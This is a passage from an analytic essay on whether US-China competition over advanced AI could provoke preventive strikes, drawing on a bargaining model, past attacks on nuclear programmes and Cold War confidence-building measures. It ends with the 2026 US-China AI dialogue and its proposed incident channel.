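In the second row, for example, waiting means an expected loss of 24. If an attack does not start a general war, the expected loss is 14, which is 2 from the attack itself plus half of the 24 expected from waiting. Attacking is better only if the risk of a general war, which would mean a loss of 100, is below about 12 per cent. Most leaders would probably expect bombing a nuclear power to carry a much higher risk, so moderate doubts about several beliefs should be enough to stop them from attacking.

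Strong doubt about just one of the beliefs can also greatly reduce the risk of war a government would accept. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates that a state that alone developed superintelligence would be more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had looked into the same question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent, because almost none of the weapons people imagine would reliably defeat a second strike. A government certain of the other three beliefs would accept a risk of general war of up to 32 per cent if it put the chance of gaining that advantage at 50 per cent, but only about 3 per cent if it put the chance at 10 per cent.

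The bottom rows of the table are less reassuring. Doubts multiply in this way only for a government that has them, and the four beliefs tend to occur together. Someone persuaded that AI will soon design its own successors at great speed will probably also think that the breakthrough is near, that it will be decisive and that nobody will catch up. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a rival's leaders are convinced, holding each belief with 95 per cent confidence, and a four in five chance that they are sceptics, holding each with 40 per cent confidence. The convinced leaders would put the chance of a ruinous shift at 81 per cent, and the sceptics would put it below 3 per cent. Using the average confidence of 51 per cent for all four beliefs gives a reassuring figure of about 7 per cent, but neither group would hold that view, and there would still be a one in five chance of facing a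 government prepared to run enormous risks.

### What American and Chinese officials seem to believe

Belief in a decisive breakthrough is easiest to find in the United States. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, describes a "sprint" view, in which the first country to obtain AGI gains lasting and probably permanent advantages. It lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk among those who hold this view. All three have a financial interest in it, but part of the American national security community holds it too.

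RAND exercises show how such a belief could affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants had to recommend how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought it gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Officials would use those procedures to raise the doubts that ought to slow a decision to attack. The results suggest that people given the same scenario can reach very different conclusions because of what they already believe about AI, though exercises do not show what a president would do.

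In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall describes whispers in war colleges and military journals about strikes, and louder calls from Silicon Valley to bomb data centres. He calls this rhetoric irresponsible and claims it is taking hold in capitals around the world. This is one speaker's impression, and he gave it while urging America to mobilise for AGI.

Chinese beliefs are harder to establish. Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concludes that the reality is a messy mixture of them all. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one.

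Such evidence bears only indirectly on whether China might attack, because it is about what China is trying to build, and the danger depends on what Chinese leaders think the United States is about to build. Still, a government convinced that AGI would decide the fate of nations would presumably be trying harder to get it, so China's more varied approach suggests that its leaders do not hold the beliefs in the bottom rows of the table. They could change their minds quickly if American systems did something startling. However, another reader of *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* expects superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product for some time, with its military uses arriving gradually, as those of computers did.

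Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma in the RAND findings for people who want to inform policymakers. Keeping leaders uninformed about a technology that may transform the world seems indefensible, yet leaders who understand how powerful it could be are the most likely to consider an attack. Explaining the limits of AI's military value along with its promise may help. A leader who accepts only the first of the six beliefs is more alarmed than before, but learning how hard it is to disarm a nuclear power gives that leader a reason to wait.

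### The proposal to consider strikes on China

In August 2026 the idea of attacking an AI project moved into mainstream policy debate in Washington. Stokes's report recommends that the US government run an exercise to explore when and how it might act against a Chinese AGI project. He thinks the government should consider the feasibility of diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and military strikes, including preventive strikes before China has succeeded. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, makes the recommendation sound less cautious than it is by describing the report as suggesting strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first.

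At an online event a week after the report appeared, Stokes said agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. He also wants planners to weigh the risk that strikes would lead to a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that attacking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

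The proposal shows that a former White House official at a well-known institute considers preventive strikes worth studying, not that the American government plans them. The same report recommends diplomatic channels with China, with AGI on the agenda. The scenario in which Stokes discusses strikes is also unusual, since the United States is ahead and China would have to overtake it through a surprise breakthrough. But Chinese officials are unlikely to read the proposal as purely academic. It gives them a reason to suspect that Washington would use force to stay ahead, which makes belief 4 easier to hold. An exercise might make war less likely by teaching American officials how badly a strike could go, but news of it might also make Beijing more afraid.

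### The Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres

During its conflict with the United States in March 2026, Iran bombed data centres that Amazon runs in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The attacks show that at least one state was willing to treat commercial data centres as military targets, and that America's nuclear weapons did not protect American-owned facilities abroad.

Iran's attacks on data centres provide little evidence about preventive war. Iran was already in a conflict, so it did not have to decide whether destroying a data centre was worth starting one. It hit targets in two small states without nuclear weapons, which is very different from bombing the American or Chinese homeland. We also can't tell from the attacks whether destroying a few buildings would set back a leading AI programme, which could move its work elsewhere. Their main effect on the risk of war over AI may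 be psychological, because planners who had thought of data centres as ordinary civilian property now have a precedent for attacking them.

### Sabotage and other paths to war

Sabotage and cyberattacks seem more likely than open war because they cost less, a government can deny responsibility for them, and it can stop them if the rival reacts badly. A government that sees only a 30 per cent chance of a ruinous shift in power might well approve a covert operation, even though it would never approve a missile strike.

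War could also begin somewhere other than a data centre. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers, in which both teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring unimaginable power. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the world's most advanced chip factories. The exercise illustrates how a policy meant to win the race without fighting could move the conflict to a place where both sides are more ready to fight, though it doesn't measure the real risk, because the moderator supplied the odds.

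A state with preventive motives may even prefer such a route. In 1914, German leaders who wanted to stop Russia's rise insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that Russia would look like the aggressor. A government worried about AI could similarly let a crisis over Taiwan escalate when it might otherwise have calmed the situation, and historians would later disagree about why the war was fought.

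Covert attacks can make such a crisis more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems had already been compromised. It would overestimate its own strength while its rival knew about the sabotage, so each could believe it had a good chance of winning. The saboteur could not easily correct its rival's mistake, because revealing the attack would forfeit the advantage.

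## What attacks on nuclear programmes show

The record of attacks on nuclear programmes is the closest evidence on how governments react to a rival's coming breakthrough. A first nuclear weapon can shift power suddenly, and aircraft can bomb the facilities where it is being developed. Much of the equipment also has civilian uses, so other governments have to judge what a rival intends to do with it.

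### When states attack

The main statistical study is Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). It covers all known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Serious consideration meant that senior leaders had authorised an attack that never happened, asked another government to help with one, or argued for one in private.

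Fuhrmann and Kreps found that three conditions made a state more likely to attack or consider it: a history of violent conflict with the other country, a highly autocratic government there, and foreign policy interests that diverged from its own. On the model's own scale, the estimated effect of past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is clearly above zero but its size is uncertain. In 2020 Fox and colleagues re-ran the original code on the same data and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but not the many historical judgements behind the data.

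In a 2009 working paper with the same title, Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers. States accepted serious consequences if they thought a rival's bomb would be a major threat to them. If the same is true of AI, threats of retaliation may do less to prevent an attack than the bargaining model implies.

Individual decisions, however, suggest that fear of the consequences can help prevent an attack. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. In the 1980s India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation, among other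 things. The two findings may be compatible, because a government that draws up plans but decides the consequences would be too severe still counts as having seriously considered an attack.

According to Fuhrmann, every country whose nuclear programme was attacked before it had a weapon was undemocratic. He suggests that other governments expect autocrats to be more reckless with a bomb. That expectation may help explain American fears of a Chinese breakthrough in AI, but American elections probably would not make Chinese leaders less afraid of an American breakthrough.

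In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) argued that Israel and the United States were less likely to attack Iran than news coverage implied. The only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel, had hit Iraq and Syria, which it had already fought in several wars, whereas Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. Israel attacked Iran in 2025, after the two countries had exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024. The attack counts against the forecast but fits the theory behind it, that a history of violence makes such strikes more likely. Such a history can develop quickly, and a clash over Taiwan could give the United States and China a new one within days.

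### Whether attacks delay a programme

In a 2011 study of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, Kreps and Fuhrmann found that peacetime attacks delayed nuclear programmes, but only modestly. Wartime attacks achieved less, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, some Iraqi sites survived because the United States had not discovered them.

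The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb. An attacker therefore has reason not to wait for good evidence, so reassurance has to begin while the programme is still young. Early attacks are also the hardest to justify under international law, because the threat is still remote.

Success also depended on the kind of programme. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their work in one place and relied on foreign suppliers. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor, France refused to help rebuild it. By 2012 Iran had spread its programme over several sites, possibly including undeclared ones, and employed enough skilled people to rebuild after an attack.

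In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer proposes a more general pattern, in which the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A country at an early stage may decide after an attack that a bomb is not worth pursuing. One that is still developing its ability to make nuclear fuel may either give up or continue. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and the attack gives it a stronger reason to want a deterrent. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis because there are too few cases to establish it. If the pattern holds for AI, attacks on the United States or China would be the least promising, because their programmes are already advanced.

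### Four cases

The table compares four confrontations.

| | US and China, 1963–64 | Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Israel, the US and Iran, 2015–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared shift | A first bomb for a hostile communist state | Growth of a small existing arsenal | A first bomb for an enemy in several wars | A first bomb, made from uranium already near weapons grade |
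| What the potential attacker knew | That China was working on a bomb, but not when it would be ready | That China had tested nuclear weapons | Where the reactor was, but not how much plutonium it could make | How much uranium Iran had declared, until June 2025 |
| Reassurance | Almost none | Talks, after months of threats | Inspectors, French technicians and a planned change of fuel | Limits and inspections from 2015, then talks |
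| Result | No attack | No attack | Attack | Attacks in 2025 and 2026 |

### China in the 1960s

President Kennedy worried that China's communist government would behave more aggressively once it had the bomb. Fuhrmann writes that his options included using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. In 1963 Kennedy also had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about restraining China, but Khrushchev was not interested. Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

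China had done very little to reassure the United States. It did not promise never to use nuclear weapons first until the day of its test, after the United States had already made its decision. The military harm expected from an attack better explains the peace. So does the modest size of the shift in power. State Department analysts had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance, so in the bargaining model the United States could expect to keep most of what it had.

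By 1969 the Soviet Union was considering an attack on Chinese nuclear facilities. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri River that March, and both governments now had nuclear weapons. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to such an attack, and the United States made its disapproval known. The Soviet and Chinese prime ministers met at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began the following month.

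The talks may have helped to end the crisis, but the Soviet Union may have held back for other reasons. China could have retaliated with the few nuclear weapons it had, or drawn the Soviet army into a long war in a vast country. A frightened government can also interpret a conciliatory step as part of the attack it fears. Chinese leaders suspected that the offer of talks was cover for a surprise attack, and they left Beijing before the Soviet delegation arrived.

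### Iraq in 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak (also spelled Osiraq), a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. The prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that doing nothing would have led to another Holocaust.

Estimates of how fast the Osiraq reactor could have produced plutonium varied widely. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* lists annual figures of about 8 kilograms from Israel, 4 from France, 2 from Iraq's own scientists and 1 from the CIA. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have had enough for one bomb in less than eight months on the Israeli estimate and in five years on the CIA's. A study for the US Congress estimated that it would probably have taken between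 10 and 30 years.

All these estimates assumed that Iraq could evade substantial safeguards. French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks nuclear facilities, were to visit as often as every two weeks, and cameras would probably have monitored the reactor between visits. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have cut off. France wanted to switch to a less enriched fuel that was poorly suited to making plutonium and could not be used in a bomb.

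Reiter concludes that inspections would probably have stopped Iraq from diverting much plutonium. Critics at the time, including a former IAEA official, thought Iraq could keep the inspectors out. It had done so for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, saying the site was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel, but the episode showed that Iraq could suspend part of the system whenever it wanted.

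Israel had better grounds for its fears about Iraq's intentions. Saddam Hussein had publicly called buying the reactor the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and in December 1979 he ordered his scientists to build a bomb. Israel therefore seems to have been roughly right that he wanted a nuclear weapon, but wrong about how soon this reactor could provide one. More accurate information would have corrected Israel's estimate of the timing, but it would also have confirmed its fears about his intentions.

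Israel also had little to lose by attacking. The raid took less than two minutes, Israel lost nobody, and Iraq was already at war with Iran. Begin would therefore have had a low threshold belief, and even a small chance that the safeguards would fail could have persuaded him to attack.

The raid's effects are still disputed. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer draws on Iraqi sources to argue that the raid started a covert weapons programme but forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon. She described Iraq's effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in CNAS, 2012).

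Reiter also doubts that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, but he treats Saddam's earlier plans as a weapons programme. The difference is partly over what counts as a programme, since a dictator can order a bomb without creating an organisation able to make one. The thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* is more favourable, saying that the raid gained time and drew international attention to Iraq. But it says Israel could get these benefits only once, because other countries would respond by hiding, scattering or reinforcing their facilities.

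Nobody can observe what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone, but it is clearer that the June 1981 raid made Iraq's nuclear programme harder to monitor. Before the raid, foreigners worked every day at the site that most worried Israel. Afterwards Iraq hid its most important work from them, and even the intense bombing of 1991 missed some of it.

### Iran from 2015 to 2026

Iran is the hardest test for reassurance, because it accepted both limits and inspections. In 2015 it agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. One of the limits was on enrichment, which raises the proportion of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power stations, whereas a bomb normally needs about 90 per cent.

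While the agreement held, Iran complied with it, and neither Israel nor the United States openly attacked. The limits kept Iran further from a bomb, and inspections would have warned other governments if it had tried to build one. Sanctions relief gave Iran something to lose by breaking the agreement. The agreement therefore addressed the expected shift in power, whereas inspections alone would only have let Iran's rivals see it coming. The agreement did not make Israel trust Iran, and three years without an open attack is only weak evidence that it prevented one, since decades had already passed without open war.

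The agreement broke down because the United States left it in 2018, although Iran was complying. President Trump called it "a giant fiction", and his administration objected that it did not limit Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. The agreement allowed the other parties to restore United Nations sanctions automatically if Iran broke its promises, but it contained no comparable penalty for an American withdrawal. Bargaining theory focuses mostly on whether a state that is growing stronger will keep its promises, but in this case the strongest state broke the bargain after an election, and verification could not prevent this.

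Iran later went far beyond the old limits. Okaz's *440 Kilograms of Iranian Uranium Unaccounted For* (2026) cites an IAEA estimate that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Reaching that level takes well over nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade material, and with a little more processing Iran would have had enough for several bombs. Iran maintained that its programme was peaceful.

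American and Iranian negotiators began talks in April 2025, after President Trump set a 60-day deadline, which passed without an agreement. On 12 June the IAEA declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The inspectors had done their job, and their measurements made the danger look more urgent. As in Iraq, outsiders had good evidence about some of the material and equipment but could not verify how the country's leaders intended to use them.

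The limits had lapsed, but Israel had also spent much of 2024 fighting Iran's allies, which probably reduced the retaliation it expected. The attack came seven years after the American withdrawal, so the end of the agreement led to war only indirectly. It allowed Iran to build up the uranium that later made an attack seem urgent, and it left both sides with less reason to believe a new promise.

After the bombing, outsiders knew less about Iran's nuclear programme because Iran stopped the IAEA from visiting the damaged sites. In February 2026 President Trump claimed that Iran had restarted the programme he had previously described as "obliterated", and nobody could check on the ground how much of either claim was true. On 28 February, during another round of negotiations, the United States and Israel started a much larger war with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Their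 stated aims included preventing an Iranian bomb, changing Iran's government and responding to its killing of protesters, so this was only partly a preventive war over nuclear weapons.

Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported in October that inspectors had still not returned to the key sites. The next month, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *We Do Not Know Where Iran's Nuclear Material Is* (2026), the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, admitted that his agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it. By then the agency had gone about 18 months without being able to track Iran's enriched uranium continuously. Asharq Al-Awsat also reported that Grossi had seen no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding the bombed facilities, so the strikes may have stopped work at those sites for the time being. But inspectors could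 no longer account for a stockpile they had once measured, which would make any future claim about an Iranian bomb harder to confirm or refute.

Iran argues that nobody can expect normal inspections of a country under attack. *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, calls the demand for them "irrational". A deputy foreign minister has said that inspectors will not get access until the war is permanently over and Iran's conditions are met. He also suspects that visits to damaged sites are meant to find out how well American weapons worked. Iran has an obvious interest in keeping its uranium hidden, but his suspicion raises a real difficulty, because an accurate account of a facility that can calm a rival still undecided about attacking can also help one that has decided to attack choose its targets.

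### What the record cannot show

The evidence is thin. Braut-Hegghammer counted only three clear cases of deliberate attacks on nuclear facilities up to 2011, excluding those in the Iran–Iraq War and the Gulf War: the Allied operations against a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Leaders have probably considered attacks more often than we know, because historians learn about abandoned plans only when governments open their archives or former officials talk.

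Nearly all the countries attacked were much weaker than the attacker or already at war with it. None of the target countries in the main statistical study had nuclear weapons, so the study cannot establish how much a nuclear arsenal deters an attack. Fuhrmann describes three occasions when people in one country called for, planned or hoped for a peacetime strike on a nuclear-armed state: the United States against the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union against China in 1969, and Libya against Israel in 1981. None led to an attack, but even if half of such episodes did, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three would pass peacefully. Israel's nuclear weapons also did not stop Iraq from firing missiles at Israel's main nuclear facility during the 1991 war, though the missiles landed nowhere near it.

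Peace is also hard to attribute to reassurance, because the states that held back often had good reason to fear the consequences of attacking. Separating the two causes requires cases in which an attack looked easy and low-risk and the other side offered strong reassurance. Iraq in 1981 comes close, and Israel attacked. Iran between 2015 and 2018 is more encouraging because it was not attacked, but attacking it would have been more difficult and dangerous. None of the four cases clearly shows that reassurance alone held back a government that could have attacked easily and at little risk.

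A study of attacks that leaders considered may underestimate how well reassurance works, because if inspections and good relations succeed early enough, nobody plans an attack and the study never includes the case. Many countries have run civilian reactors under IAEA safeguards for decades without their neighbours threatening to bomb them. But most of these countries probably never wanted a bomb, so their experience is weak evidence about how to reassure the rival of a state that does want the technology, as both the American and Chinese governments do with better AI.

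### How AI differs

Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas the Iranian government that signed the nuclear agreement also controlled the enrichment plants. An American president would be making promises about systems owned by several competing firms, and officials may not know what each firm has achieved. A rival might doubt that the government could keep even a sincere promise. But companies can publish evidence about their work without waiting for a treaty, and their employees can leave and talk about it.

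Unlike Iraq's reactor or a stock of enriched uranium, an AI model is easy to copy. Once a company has trained a model, it can store copies in many places. Destroying the data centre that produced the model would then not destroy the model, although an attacker could still reduce the computing power available to run the copies or train a successor. Because copies could survive an attack, a frightened government has a reason to strike before the crucial model exists, when the evidence of danger is weakest. But copying could also make an attack unnecessary, because a state could catch up by stealing its rival's model.

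Computing power is also more widely spread. Israel needed to destroy one facility in Iraq and one in Syria, but large AI companies use many data centres in several countries. The biggest training runs still work best with huge numbers of chips in one place, though a company worried about attack could divide its work among more sites if it accepted slower and more expensive training. A foreign intelligence service might then find it harder to identify the important targets and to be confident that no dangerous project was under way.

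Civilian uses did not protect nuclear facilities. Iraq repeatedly bombed the power station that Iran was building at Bushehr, and Israel bombed Osiraq, although it was officially a civilian reactor under international safeguards. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power stations special protection from attack, whereas data centres have only the general protection given to civilian property. However, data centres are more closely tied to the rest of the economy than a research reactor is. A strike could interrupt banks, hospitals and businesses, including some in countries friendly to the attacker, which would do the attacker more political damage.

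The same ties make limits on AI more expensive. Iran could hold its enrichment to 3.67 per cent and still fuel a power station, because a bomb needs much more highly enriched uranium. AI has no equally clear dividing line. The chips that serve a company's customers can also run the automated research that a rival fears, and a model good enough to speed up medicine or engineering may be good enough to help design its successor. A government that accepted strict limits to reduce the military danger could therefore lose much of the economic benefit too.

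## Confidence-building measures and crisis communication

Confidence-building measures cost less than limits on AI, because each side can go on building what it likes. They work in four ways:

- Notification means announcing in advance an activity that could look threatening, such as a large military exercise.
- Observation means letting the other side's officers watch the activity or inspect it at short notice.
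- Rules of conduct forbid particular dangerous acts, such as aiming guns at each other's ships.
- Direct lines let leaders or officers reach each other quickly when something has gone wrong.

Rules of conduct mainly prevent accidents. Direct lines help after an accident, when one side has to decide whether it is under attack. Notification reduces false alarms by explaining an activity before a rival's intelligence service detects it, and observation lets the rival check the explanation. Over many years, notices and visits can also make military planners less likely to assume the worst, because they learn what a rival's normal activity looks like.

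These are all information problems, and the measures do little about the commitment problem. A state that gained overwhelming power from AI could still answer its hotline and announce its exercises while dictating terms to its rival. In the bargaining model, a hotline changes neither the true chance of a ruinous shift in power nor how the weaker state would fare afterwards. But the two problems interact, because a government that expects to have to fight sooner or later needs less evidence to treat an accident as the start of an attack. Preventing accidents and false alarms is therefore especially valuable between states that also have a motive for preventive war.

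### The hotline and the rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct line, which carried typed messages rather than speech. Its first serious test was the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship. Soviet vessels were following the American fleet, so Moscow had some means of checking his claim.

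Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the fleet closer. Leaders can also lie over a hotline. When President Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed the head of that government.

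The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required each navy to keep clear of the other's formations, refrain from mock attacks and give several days' warning of dangerous activities. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

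John Lehman, the American navy secretary in the mid-1980s, said that incidents became much rarer. Sean Lynn-Jones (1985) credits the agreement with part of this improvement in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*. But the agreement did not cover submerged submarines and could not settle disputes about where ships had a right to sail. In 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because Moscow rejected the American claim to a right of passage there.

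### Exercises that could look like war

In November 1983 NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in a headquarters exercise called Able Archer. Soviet intelligence officers were already looking for signs of a surprise attack, and the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. The hotline between Washington and Moscow had existed for twenty years but was little use against this kind of alarm, because leaders call to reassure a rival only if they realise that the rival is afraid.

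Historians disagree about how dangerous the episode was. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Simon Miles disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), arguing that Soviet leaders did not really expect an attack.

The 1986 Stockholm Document introduced much stricter rules for military activities in Europe. The 35 participating states had to give 42 days' notice of any land exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers to the larger ones. A state that doubted another's account of its activities could demand an inspection, which the other state could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987.

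These rules would not have applied to Able Archer, because the exercise moved few troops. The problem is worse with AI, because a training run is much harder to recognise from outside than a tank army. A government could announce its largest training runs, but its rival could do little to check the announcement without some form of inspection.

### Whether the measures caused the calm

Governments often adopt confidence-building measures when relations are already improving, which makes their effect hard to isolate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline in the same summer that they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. They signed the naval agreement at a summit that also produced their first limits on nuclear forces. The Soviet Union accepted inspections at Stockholm after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. The political conditions that made each agreement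 possible may have contributed more to the calm that followed than the agreement itself did.

The naval agreement is the best evidence that confidence-building measures have an effect of their own, because it outlasted the good relations that produced it. The American and Soviet navies continued to use it after the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

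There is also some statistical evidence from ceasefires after wars between states. Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) found that peace lasted longer where the ceasefire included more measures to make attacking less attractive, reduce uncertainty and manage accidents. This counts against the view that agreements merely reflect good relations. But many of these measures, such as demilitarised zones and peacekeepers, are far stronger than a hotline.

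The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. China cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that breaks off contact in protest will tend to do so in a crisis, when a direct line would be most useful. An AI channel run by technical staff might survive such a protest more easily than one between defence ministers, as the navies' annual meetings did.

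### From Geneva to the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks about the dangers of AI in November 2023, during a summit in Woodside, California. More detailed talks followed in Geneva in May 2024. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the meeting was disappointing. The Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser at the time, thinks Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

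That November President Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Peru, affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording is narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. An AI system could still analyse warning data and recommend a launch, as long as a person made the final decision. The two leaders offered no way to check whether either side was complying.

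Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found little interest. The administration's attitude changed in spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon afterwards that Washington had issued no similar statement.

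The dialogue eventually began as part of the trade negotiations. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it and, according to China, had held a first session by late September (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and both governments then published nearly identical short texts.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts. In the American text, the countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese text uses "AI" instead of "SI". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the channel is not limited to systems that far exceed humans. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said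 it respected the American wording but kept its own. In both texts, the countries also promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November.

Another result of the summit was China's announcement that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication, which could be more useful than the AI channel in a confrontation over Taiwan. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump as saying that America would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its AI to China, because America was leading by at least a year. That is longer than most estimates of the gap, so a Chinese official who believed him would have more reason to fear a decisive American lead.

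### The November meetings

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next round of talks to include exchanges on testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in control and reporting serious incidents. VOA noted in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention the incident channel. On the same day, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly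 of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the same press conference, Trump repeated his belief that whoever wins in AI wins overall. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips had taken effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, so Chinese leaders heard an offer of joint safeguards while Trump was tightening controls meant to keep China behind.

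Taiwan's United Daily News (2026) reported that the next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November and that the incident channel was among the subjects already agreed in principle. The two leaders could meet again soon afterwards, since Trump expects Xi at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the Russian newspaper AiF (2026).

### What the incident channel still lacks

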